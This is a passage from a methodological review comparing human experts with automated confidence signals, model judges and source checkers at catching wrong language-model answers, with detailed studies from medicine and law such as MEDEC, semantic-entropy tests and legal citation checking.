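Researchers can estimate precision in practice from such an enriched set by using the formula from the first section, or by removing some of the wrong answers and running the test again. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022) gives an example methods statement that describes retesting with the share of positive cases cut to 50%, 10% and 1% of its original value. Neither method corrects for experts who read more suspiciously because so many answers are wrong.

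### Establishing which answers are wrong

The experts being tested should not also write the answer key, because any mistake they made in both would be marked correct. The people who write the key also need more time or better references than the experts get during the test. Otherwise the key is no more reliable than the judgments it is used to grade.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a shared source can distort the result. They used a prompted language model to label the answers, and its labels were right 75% of the time. A model judge with nearly the same prompt scored an F1 (an average of precision and sensitivity) of 0.93 against those labels, but only 0.69 against human labels.

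Human labels contain errors too. The researchers' 18 annotators were correct about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so each answer received several votes. A review should also include answers that seem correct. The 63 errors the Finnish oncologist found are a minimum, because the 78 answers reviewed would not include any errors that the automatic grader had passed.

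A fair test must also score every expert and signal on the same unit, whether a whole answer, a single claim or a phrase. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same marked passage scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks characters, words, names or sentences.

### What each checker may consult, and for how long

A confidence signal is computed without looking anything up, so experts and signals can never have equal information. Researchers can instead test each under the conditions it would have in practice and report those conditions. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, code reviewers could run the program and read manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Their results are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do in five minutes. If the time available varies in practice, researchers can test experts under both a short and a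 long limit, with different answers to check under each.

If the experts can't look anything up but the software can, the test mostly measures the value of searching. It doesn't show whether the software would beat an expert who had the same documents.

Instructions also affect how experts perform. A volunteer who knows that half the notes contain an error will keep looking for one, while a doctor signing routine notes may not. The signal's score is the same in both cases. The test closest to practice gives experts their ordinary task, such as approving a note for the record, with a realistic share of errors.

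Researchers also use "expert" loosely. Chen and colleagues describe their labels as "expert annotations", but the annotator qualifications they list are fluent English and two rounds of training. Measuring a medical student's sensitivity does not establish a specialist's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that researchers train and pay participants properly and publish each person's answers with their profile. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should disclose differences between the human and AI tests, such as grading people only on questions in their own specialty.

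### Choosing the threshold and comparing

Researchers should set the signal's threshold on one batch of answers and test it on another. If they pick the best threshold after seeing the test results, the signal gets an advantage that no expert has. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report this procedure alongside the score.

An expert and a signal are easiest to compare when they have the same false-alarm rate. If an expert flags 10% of correct answers, researchers can use the first batch to find the threshold at which the signal also flags 10%, then compare the share of wrong answers each one flags in the second batch. The signal's false-alarm rate may differ on the new answers, so they should report the actual rate. An exact match may not be possible with semantic entropy, because many answers can share a score of 0 and a threshold must flag all of them or none.

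Researchers should also count how many wrong answers both checkers caught, only the expert caught, only the signal caught, and neither caught. Two checkers that each catch 60% of the wrong answers might catch the same ones or, together, all of them.

### Setting one expert beside an AUROC

Many studies publish only a signal's AUROC, which a reader cannot compare directly with an expert's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. A rough conversion is possible under an assumption about the signal's doubt scores. Suppose the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and the wrong answers average *d* standard deviations higher. Then

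AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2), so *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct answer. The share of wrong answers above that threshold is

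sensitivity = Φ(*d* − 1.28).

An AUROC of 0.76 gives Φ⁻¹(0.76) = 0.706 and *d* = 1.00. The sensitivity is then Φ(1.00 − 1.28) = Φ(−0.28), or about 39%. The next table compares this and other illustrative values with an expert who catches 70% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

| Checker | *d* | Sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, AUROC 0.62 | 0.43 | 20% |
| Signal, AUROC 0.76 | 1.00 | 39% |
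| Expert | – | 70% |
| Signal, AUROC 0.97 | 2.66 | 92% |

A signal would need an AUROC of about 0.90 to match this expert, whose sensitivity is 70%. A signal with an AUROC of 0.76 catches little more than half as many errors as the expert, so AUROC and sensitivity should not be compared directly.

The results from Obeso and colleagues in the previous section can test the assumption because they include both AUROC and sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate. In all 16 cases, the converted sensitivity is within 10 percentage points of the measured one. One of the larger errors is for semantic entropy on long factual answers, where an AUROC of 0.71 converts to a sensitivity of 31%, but the measured figure was 39%. The conversion can therefore reveal a large gap between an expert and a signal, but it can't reliably show which is better when they are close.

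In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) measured how well token entropy identified models' own errors on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Each cell gives the published AUROC, then the sensitivity it converts to at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Subject | Phi-4 | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.60 / 18% | 0.77 / 41% |
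| Law | 0.50 / 10% | 0.69 / 28% |
| Computer science | 0.61 / 19% | 0.78 / 42% |
| Biology | 0.73 / 34% | 0.83 / 53% |

The same signal ranges from useless to moderately good, depending on the model and the subject. No expert judged these answers, so we can't tell from the figures whether an expert would have caught more of the wrong ones than the signal did.

### Several experts and the uncertainty of the result

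Averaging several experts' sensitivities and false-alarm rates separately underrates the experts, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) explain in *Docs are ROCs*. Suppose a cautious expert catches 40% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a more suspicious one catches 90% with a rate of 30%. Under the assumption above, each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as a signal with an AUROC of 0.90. But their average sensitivity of 65% and average false-alarm rate of 16% correspond to an AUROC of only 0.84.

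Fitting one summary curve to all the experts' results avoids the distortion caused by averaging them into a single point. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted such a curve for 22 dermatologists judging skin lesions. The area under it was 0.97, against 0.94 for the image-recognition model in the same study. The dermatologists' averaged point had fallen below the model's curve, which made them look worse than the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' results off a published chart by eye, so the 0.97 is approximate.

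Sample size limits what any comparison can show. If an expert catches 70 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for sensitivity is roughly 61% to 79%, and it applies only to that expert. If three experts catch 55%, 70% and 85%, the average is 70%, but the interval for the average expert is about 37 percentage points either way. With ten experts who differ as much, it shrinks to about 11 points.

The bootstrap, a common method, can account for both sources of uncertainty. Software draws a new set of answers and a new set of experts at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between experts and signal. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. With only three or four experts, this interval too is unreliable.

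Confidence intervals that don't account for which experts were chosen can make a difference look more certain than it is. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer re-examined a claim that a model significantly outperformed four radiologists at finding pneumonia on X-rays. The area under the radiologists' summary curve was 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83 that included the model's 0.77. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) also found that typical samples in medical imaging are often too small to support claims that one method beats another.

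### Checklist for reading a study

- Did the model make the errors while trying to be right, or did someone plant or request them?
- What share of the answers was wrong, and how does that compare with the reader's own workplace?
- Who set the answer key, and did any of them also take the test?
- What qualification did the experts hold, and was it in the field of the questions?
- What could each checker look up, and how long did the experts have?
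- Did the experts know that errors were present, or how many?
- Is the software a confidence signal, a model judge or a source checker?
- Did the researchers choose the threshold on separate answers?
- Do the sensitivities refer to the same answers and the same false-alarm rate?
- How many wrong answers and how many experts were there, and does the interval allow for both?

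## Physicians and medical answers

In the studies below, researchers never tested clinicians and automated confidence signals on finding the same wrong medical answers. They compared clinicians with laypeople or model judges, usually on planted errors, and tested the signals on exam questions with known answers.

### Clinicians who know they are looking for errors

For the *MEDHALU* study, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 30 experts and 30 laypeople in the UK through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. The experts needed at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, but the entry criteria did not include clinical experience. Each person had two hours to check 50 answers, which is less than two and a half minutes each. Three experts and three laypeople checked each of the 500 answers. The experts said they used their own knowledge and reference sites such as UpToDate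 and the NHS website.

The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false answers and for correct ones. Experts scored about 0.70, laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4, as a judge, 0.56. About three-quarters of the answers were false, so guessing by coin toss would score about 0.47.

The results depended heavily on where the questions came from. Each cell in the table gives macro-F1, then approximate sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The last two are calculated from the published accuracy and recall and the share of false answers in the full set.

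| Questions | Average length | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by medical experts (HealthQA) | 8 words | 0.79 / 78% / 10% | 0.65 / 59% / 9% | 0.57 / 47% / 13% |
| Consumers' questions about drugs (MedicationQA) | 7 words | 0.71 / 73% / 27% | 0.57 / 55% / 33% | 0.55 / 45% / 17% |
| Consumers' questions to a medical library (LiveQA) | 42 words | 0.57 / 60% / 44% | 0.47 / 47% / 39% | 0.52 / 63% / 57% |

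The experts caught more than three-quarters of the false answers to short, clear questions, with few false alarms. They did worse on long consumer questions, which often include personal circumstances. In one, an airport worker asks when they can return to work without exposing people to shingles. The experts wrongly flagged almost half of the correct answers to these long questions. Their verdicts were right only 59% of the time, while flagging every answer would have been right about 71% of the time. Only about 60 of the 500 questions were of this type, so these figures are rough.

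The experts' difficulty may come partly from the answer key, in which an answer counted as false if it didn't address the question, even if it contained no false statement. For example, someone asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the answer only warns them to be careful. An expert could reasonably call that answer unhelpful but true.

The study also reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.83 between the experts and the answer key. Kappa can't exceed the share of verdicts that match the key, which is the experts' accuracy, and that was 0.81 at best. The two results therefore can't both describe the same verdicts.

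When the researchers added the experts' reasoning to GPT-4's prompt, its macro-F1 rose by five to seven points. GPT-4 evidently lacked medical information as well as skill at judging answers, but a hospital could get this gain only by having an expert review each answer first.

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha and colleagues tested two doctors and several models on clinical notes. Each note was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The models read all 925 test notes, and the doctors read 569 of them. The models' rates in the next table follow from the published results. The doctors' rates are estimates that assume their notes had the same mix of errors as the full set.

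| Checker | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | about 71% | about 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (model judge) | 70% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview (model judge) | 67% | 95% | 62% |

OpenAI's o1-preview caught nearly every error but also flagged most of the correct notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that doctors still outperform models. The doctors were more accurate, but accuracy depends on how readily a checker flags notes. Under the bell-curve assumption in the previous section, the table's rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 for Doctor 1, 0.83 for o1-preview, 0.79 for Doctor 2 and 0.78 for Claude. A version of o1-preview that flagged notes less readily might therefore have done better than one of the two doctors, although nobody tested this.

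All of these false-alarm rates would be too high for routine notes. If 4% of notes contained an error, about 13% of Doctor 1's flags and about 6% of o1-preview's would be right.

A doctor can also correctly flag a note but misidentify the error. On notes from real hospitals, Doctor 1's verdicts were right 76% of the time, but only 42% of the time when the doctor also had to identify the faulty sentence. In a note based on an exam question, a woman with anaemia and heartburn had a stool test when she needed an endoscopy. Doctor 1 objected instead to the follow-up of an earlier cervical biopsy, and Doctor 2 marked the note as correct.

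The models' accuracy also depended on the source of the notes. o1-preview correctly judged 73% of the notes based on published exam questions, but only 58% of the private hospital notes. The researchers suspect that its training data included similar exam material.

These models are now old, but later ones show the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on the *MEDEC* notes. With instructions alone, the models missed many errors, especially unusual ones and those in notes full of abbreviations. Adding ten random worked examples to the prompt helped them catch more errors but raised the false-alarm rate. Choosing the ten examples for their similarity to the note lowered the false-alarm rate by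 about 15% and helped the models find the faulty sentence more often. The study didn't test a new group of doctors, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would beat a clinician on the same notes.

### Clinicians using AI advice in their own work

Finding a model's errors is only part of the task for a doctor who uses it to make a diagnosis or write a letter. In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. One group received sound advice. The other received advice with errors planted in three cases and scored about 14 percentage points lower. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

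The researchers interpret the loss as automation bias. A reply to the trial argues that bad information ordinarily has this effect, since people also reason worse after a wrong suggestion from a colleague or a textbook. The trial can't settle this, because it compared good advice with bad advice from the same kind of source. Telling the two explanations apart would have required a third group that received the same errors under a human doctor's name. Teaching doctors to distrust machines would help only if they trust machines too much, whereas removing or flagging wrong advice would help under either explanation.

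Experienced radiologists are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but their accuracy still falls. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The task used images and a single rating, so the size of the effect may be different for a page of text.

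Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. A few of the drafts contained errors that could harm the patient. Each error was missed by most of the doctors, and more than a third of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

None of these clinicians saw a confidence signal. A 2026 trial of colour-coded confidence, covered in a later section, tested whether one helps.

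### Confidence signals on medical exam questions

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 1,644 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. GPT-4o wrote ten short answers to each question, and about half of its final answers were right.

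Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, its count-only version 0.75, and perplexity 0.62. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, these AUROCs convert to sensitivities of 39% for semantic entropy and 20% for perplexity. If half the answers were wrong, about 80% of the answers semantic entropy flagged would be wrong, but it would miss about 60% of the wrong answers. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, reports the same AUROCs for semantic entropy and perplexity on 1,670 questions.

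Semantic entropy's AUROC varied with the sampling temperature and the length of the answers. When the researchers drew answers at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1, it fell to 0.71, because the model repeated itself more often whether it was right or wrong. It was 0.73 on answers longer than 60 characters, though these are still very short compared with a clinical summary.

For the study's main result, GPT-4o judged whether its own answers matched the correct ones. Three certified specialists also made this judgment for 105 randomly chosen questions. Measured against the specialists' verdicts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.00, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.57. These figures measure the two automated signals, not the specialists, who saw the correct answers. Nobody measured how many errors the specialists would have caught without them.

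Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy works better than GPT-4o's marking had suggested. This is plausible, because mistakes in an answer key usually lower a good signal's AUROC. But the specialists could see how the answers were grouped when they marked them. Ten answers in one group look more convincing than ten spread over six groups, and semantic entropy measures this spread, so seeing the groups may have biased the marking in its favour. A stricter test would have shown the specialists one answer at a time, without the groups.

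The automatic marking had a flaw that favoured semantic entropy. If two or more groups of answers with the same meaning tied for the largest, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. Ten answers with ten different meanings were therefore always marked wrong, and they also had the highest possible entropy. In practice, the software would still have to show the doctor one of those answers, and it might be right.

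The specialists also checked how the software had grouped the answers. The grouping was correct for only 30% of the questions, with every group having a single meaning and no two groups sharing one. The signal still worked because AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks the answers. If the software splits one meaning into two groups, the entropy rises, but it may stay below the entropy of a question to which the model gives six different answers. An operator still can't rely on the number of groups, because a rule such as "flag any answer with more than one group" would flag answers that differ only in wording.

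Even when all ten answers formed a single group, the specialists judged that group wrong about 10% of the time. Semantic entropy does not detect these confident errors.

Results from other medical tests vary with the model. *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and Gallo, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended patient cases. Agreement between repeated answers was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 when software compared the answers by meaning. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

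The signals can be almost useless with weaker models. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) found AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.63 for semantic entropy with two small Llama 2 models. The smaller model answered 30% of the US licensing-style questions correctly. The researchers attribute the low AUROCs to confident errors.

### Differences between medical specialties

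In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The questions were multiple-choice, so the software grouped repeated answers by the option chosen. Semantic entropy gave the best results overall, but its performance varied by specialty, question type and model.

The most accurate model often did not have the best confidence signal. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the small Llama-3.2-3B got about 51% of the questions right, yet its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than any larger model's. A biomedical version of Llama was the most accurate model on questions about procedures, at 72%, but its semantic entropy performed worst on those questions. A hospital can't assume that a more accurate or more specialised model also has a better signal for wrong answers.

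More accurate models were not always better calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% versus 85%) but less well calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports a similar mismatch for the stated confidence of newer models. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.

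Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that takes less computation, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It combines the length of the reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times the word "Wait" appears. They fitted a formula to these three counts on 40% of the test questions and evaluated it on the rest. With the two reasoning models they tried, the signal performed almost as well as semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question. It requires access to the written reasoning and a set of questions with known answers to fit the formula.

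Another of their methods gives the clinician a short list of options instead of a score. The software builds the list from 20 repeated answers and is designed to include the right option 90% of the time. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, the lists contained the right option 94% of the time and averaged 1.2 options. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 86%, and the method missed its target in five of the six specialties tested and came within half a percentage point of it in the sixth. No clinicians took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether such lists would help them find errors.

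### A source checker for cardiology guidelines

Cardiology has detailed guidelines that software can check statements against. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a source checker built on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without consulting sources, so its errors occurred naturally. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into single claims and compared every general claim with five retrieved guideline passages. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search methods and reviewed all 606 claims that it marked as refuted.

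| Result of the review | Refuted claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision was between 45% and 51%, depending on the search method. An internist with more than ten years' experience confirmed the refutations that the reviewers counted as real errors, but the study doesn't report the same check for the 235 they counted as software mistakes. GPT-5.4, as a second judge, agreed with the software on 113 of them. The true precision may therefore be somewhat higher, although GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers.

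The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the software had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. After weighting for how they had chosen the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong (interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Since the software had caught 284 errors, its sensitivity was roughly 39% (interval 23% to 75%). Its false-alarm rate was only about 2%, but its precision was still low because only about one claim in twenty was wrong.

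A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the review confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages exclude errors that no run found. Disagreement between judges also helped identify errors. Of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of those it did not dispute. A clinician with little time would find more errors by checking the disputed claims first, although the comparison included only 11 disputed claims.

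The system also rewrote the claims it refuted, which removed most of the errors. Only 1.7% of the final answers contained a confirmed error. But the system still refuted some claims in those answers, and of the 49 genuine errors among them, 17 (35%) came from the rewriting. In some cases the system had refuted a correct claim and replaced it with a wrong one. Showing refuted claims to a clinician with the relevant guideline passage would avoid these automatic errors, but the clinician would have to review about two flags for every real error.

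### Which checker suits which medical error

Missing patient information is the hardest problem for software. If a doctor asks for a meropenem dose without mentioning that the child's kidneys are injured, a model may give the usual dose every time. Semantic entropy misses this error, and a source checker may confirm that the dose matches the guideline for children with healthy kidneys. Only someone who knows the patient or reads the record can notice the omission. The clinicians in these studies worked from written cases and questions, so the results don't show how often a treating doctor would notice it.

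Models don't reliably recognise such gaps themselves. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "insufficient information" in 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Some of the five models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence, though removing an answer option is different from leaving out a fact about the patient. A second test kept the original options and added warnings that details of the case might be incomplete. The warnings hardly changed the models' accuracy, and only GPT-5's stated confidence stayed close to its accuracy, which was 82% to 84%. This second test is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the cases were unchanged and a model was right to keep its answer.

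A model that learned an outdated threshold will tend to repeat it confidently, and a doctor who trained under the same guideline may make the same mistake. A source checker with the current text is better suited to catching these errors. In the cardiology study, the reviewers did not count the 37 claims that followed another version of the guidance as real errors. If those versions were older, a clinician would want the claims flagged, and counting them would raise the share of useful refutations from 47% to 53%.

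Many guideline errors are too small to notice from memory. Of the 59 confirmed errors, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". One of the claims that the software wrongly accepted gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170. A cardiologist reading quickly could easily miss this error, so experts need the guideline open when they check such claims.

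Confidence signals work better on invented facts, because a model that lacks the fact often makes up a different detail each time it answers. The probes described earlier, which score every token, are designed to detect this kind of error. A clinician can settle a doubtful case by looking up the drug, study or guideline section. But pure invention was uncommon in the cardiology answers, where only six of the 59 confirmed errors cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain.

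Evidence is mixed on whether confidence signals detect faulty reasoning. In the obstetrics study, GPT-4o got 39% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 56% of the factual ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on the reasoning questions and 0.74 on the factual ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, which covers problems on which models reason too rigidly, even the best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave consistent answers far more often than their low accuracy justified.

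Clinicians can catch a faulty diagnosis by working through the case. In *MEDEC*, one doctor detected 83% of the planted diagnosis errors and another detected 72%. Both knew they were looking for errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, however, physicians were using a model's advice to reach a diagnosis, and planted errors in that advice lowered their scores.

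## Lawyers and legal answers

Legal answers usually cite court decisions or statutes, so a reader can check part of an answer by looking up its sources. Researchers have counted wrong citations that reached the courts, tested software that looks up citations, and measured how confident older models were on questions about cases. None of the studies below tested both lawyers and a confidence signal on the same answers.

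### What it takes to find each kind of error

A US citation has several parts, and each can be wrong on its own. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, a printed series, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The court and the year come last.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists five types of citation error drawn from real court filings. The table adds a sixth type of error, a bad argument with sound citations. The last column is based on how confidence signals work, not on tests of each type of error.

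| Error | What reveals it | Could a confidence signal catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | Often, if the invented details change between answers |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A database lookup | Often, for the same reason |
| The page number is wrong | A copy of the decision with the printed page numbers | Sometimes, if the software scores the number separately |
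| The quotation is not in the decision | A word-by-word comparison with the decision | Poorly |
| The case does not support the statement | Reading and understanding the decision | Only if the model's account of the case varies |
| The citations are sound but the argument is bad | Legal knowledge | Only if the model's reasoning varies |

Anyone with access to the right database can find a case name that doesn't match its reference number. In one filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from Westlaw, a subscription database. A search for that number returns a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

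Semantic entropy is badly suited to detecting misquotations. If a model changes a word in a quotation but keeps the sense, all the versions have the same meaning and the entropy is 0. Token probabilities might reveal the changed word, but only if the model was unsure of it.

A lawyer can reject some wrong answers without looking anything up, because they conflict with what every lawyer knows. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Westlaw's AI research tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The tool also wrote that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received part of the loan money back. The Supreme Court decided the opposite, but a lawyer who doesn't know the case would have to read it to find out.

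An accurate description of a real case can still mislead if a later court has overruled the decision. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. CourtListener, the free database that Liu and colleagues used, lacks this information, so finding a case there does not show that it is still good law.

### Invented citations in court filings

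Liu and colleagues combined their own search with public lists and identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. The number has grown every year, and a rising share comes from people representing themselves rather than from lawyers.

In each of these filings, the person who filed it missed the error and someone else noticed it later. Many wrong citations therefore reach the courts, but researchers can't calculate lawyers' sensitivity from this count without also knowing how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing and how many nobody has noticed. The count also leaves out memos and letters of advice, which no court or opposing lawyer normally reads.

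Many of the filers probably never checked. Some lawyers told judges they didn't have time, and some people without a lawyer didn't know that a model could invent a case. These filings are evidence about working habits, but they don't show how well lawyers would find errors if they looked for them.

Citations from newer models still need to be checked. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were to nonexistent cases or gave the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% with the first GPT-4o models in 2024, but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a document with 20 citations would contain one or two bad ones on average.

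The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other sources, so an experienced lawyer might well recognise it. For one GPT-4o model, the median was 105. As the cited cases become more obscure, a lawyer's memory becomes less useful for spotting an invented one.

### How well source checkers find wrong citations

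Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test software on this task. They took 1,000 from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are language models' statements about what a court decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They tested the software on 390 of the texts.

One system let GPT-5 search CourtListener and the web and read the decisions it found, for up to 30 steps per text. This makes it a source checker, so its results are not evidence about confidence signals or about lawyers. It caught 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 of 55.0%. F1 combines precision *P* and sensitivity *R*, so the precision follows from the other two figures:

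F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408.

The researchers' own results table also gives 40.8%. About three in five of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were therefore correct.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search (model judge) | 58% | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5 with search (source checker) | 84% | 41% | 55% |
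| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search (source checker) | 63% | 76% | 69% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting its models use tools, had the best F1 score but missed more than a third of the errors. A law firm that wants to miss few errors might prefer GPT-5, if someone has time to check the false alarms.

In daily use, there would be more false alarms for each real error. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong. If 6.6% were wrong, as in the GPT-5.1 documents, and both systems kept their sensitivity and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to about 13% for GPT-5 and 41% for Claude Code. These are rough estimates, since the two figures for wrong citations don't cover the same types of error.

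With search, GPT-5 caught all the non-existent cases and mismatched names, 95% of the misquotations, 83% of the misdescribed decisions and 53% of the wrong page numbers. The non-existent cases were relatively easy to catch because the researchers cited series of law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A lawyer might spot that at a glance. A model can also invent a case in a real series with a plausible volume and page, which is harder to dismiss.

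The result on page numbers was poor partly because the systems lacked access to them. For many cases, only the subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis have the printed page numbers. About 20% of the decisions that the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A lawyer with a subscription could easily check the page numbers for these decisions, and presumably so could software with the same access.

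Gaps in the free database also cause false alarms. The test texts included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, flagged 66%, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the case was invented. The bibliographic checkers described earlier made the same mistake with scientific papers.

The test texts were also much shorter than real documents. Half had no more than two citations, while the longest brief in the researchers' collection has over 1,000. Even on these short texts, GPT-5 took 15 steps on average, and it hit the 30-step limit on 30% of the texts.

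### Real cases cited for something they do not say

Commercial legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which makes invented cases less likely. Magesh and colleagues tested whether this also prevents other errors. Between March and May 2024, they put just over 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said.

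| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 62% | about 17% |

These figures are too old to rank current products, but the types of error are still relevant. The tools confused one side's argument with the court's decision, or a lower court's ruling with the ruling that replaced it. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

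Magesh and colleagues suggest that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also take longer to find, because the reader must open each source and compare it with the statement. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements to check and more chances for error. Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled decision without citing it in the text, so the reader had no reference to check.

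Software does much better on this task if it already has the right decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a statement. The 3,396 statements imitate the short notes that lawyers add after a citation to explain what a case decided. A language model wrote the supported statements, then altered them to create ones that the decision contradicted or did not address. This tests the second half of a source checker's work, after it has found the decision.

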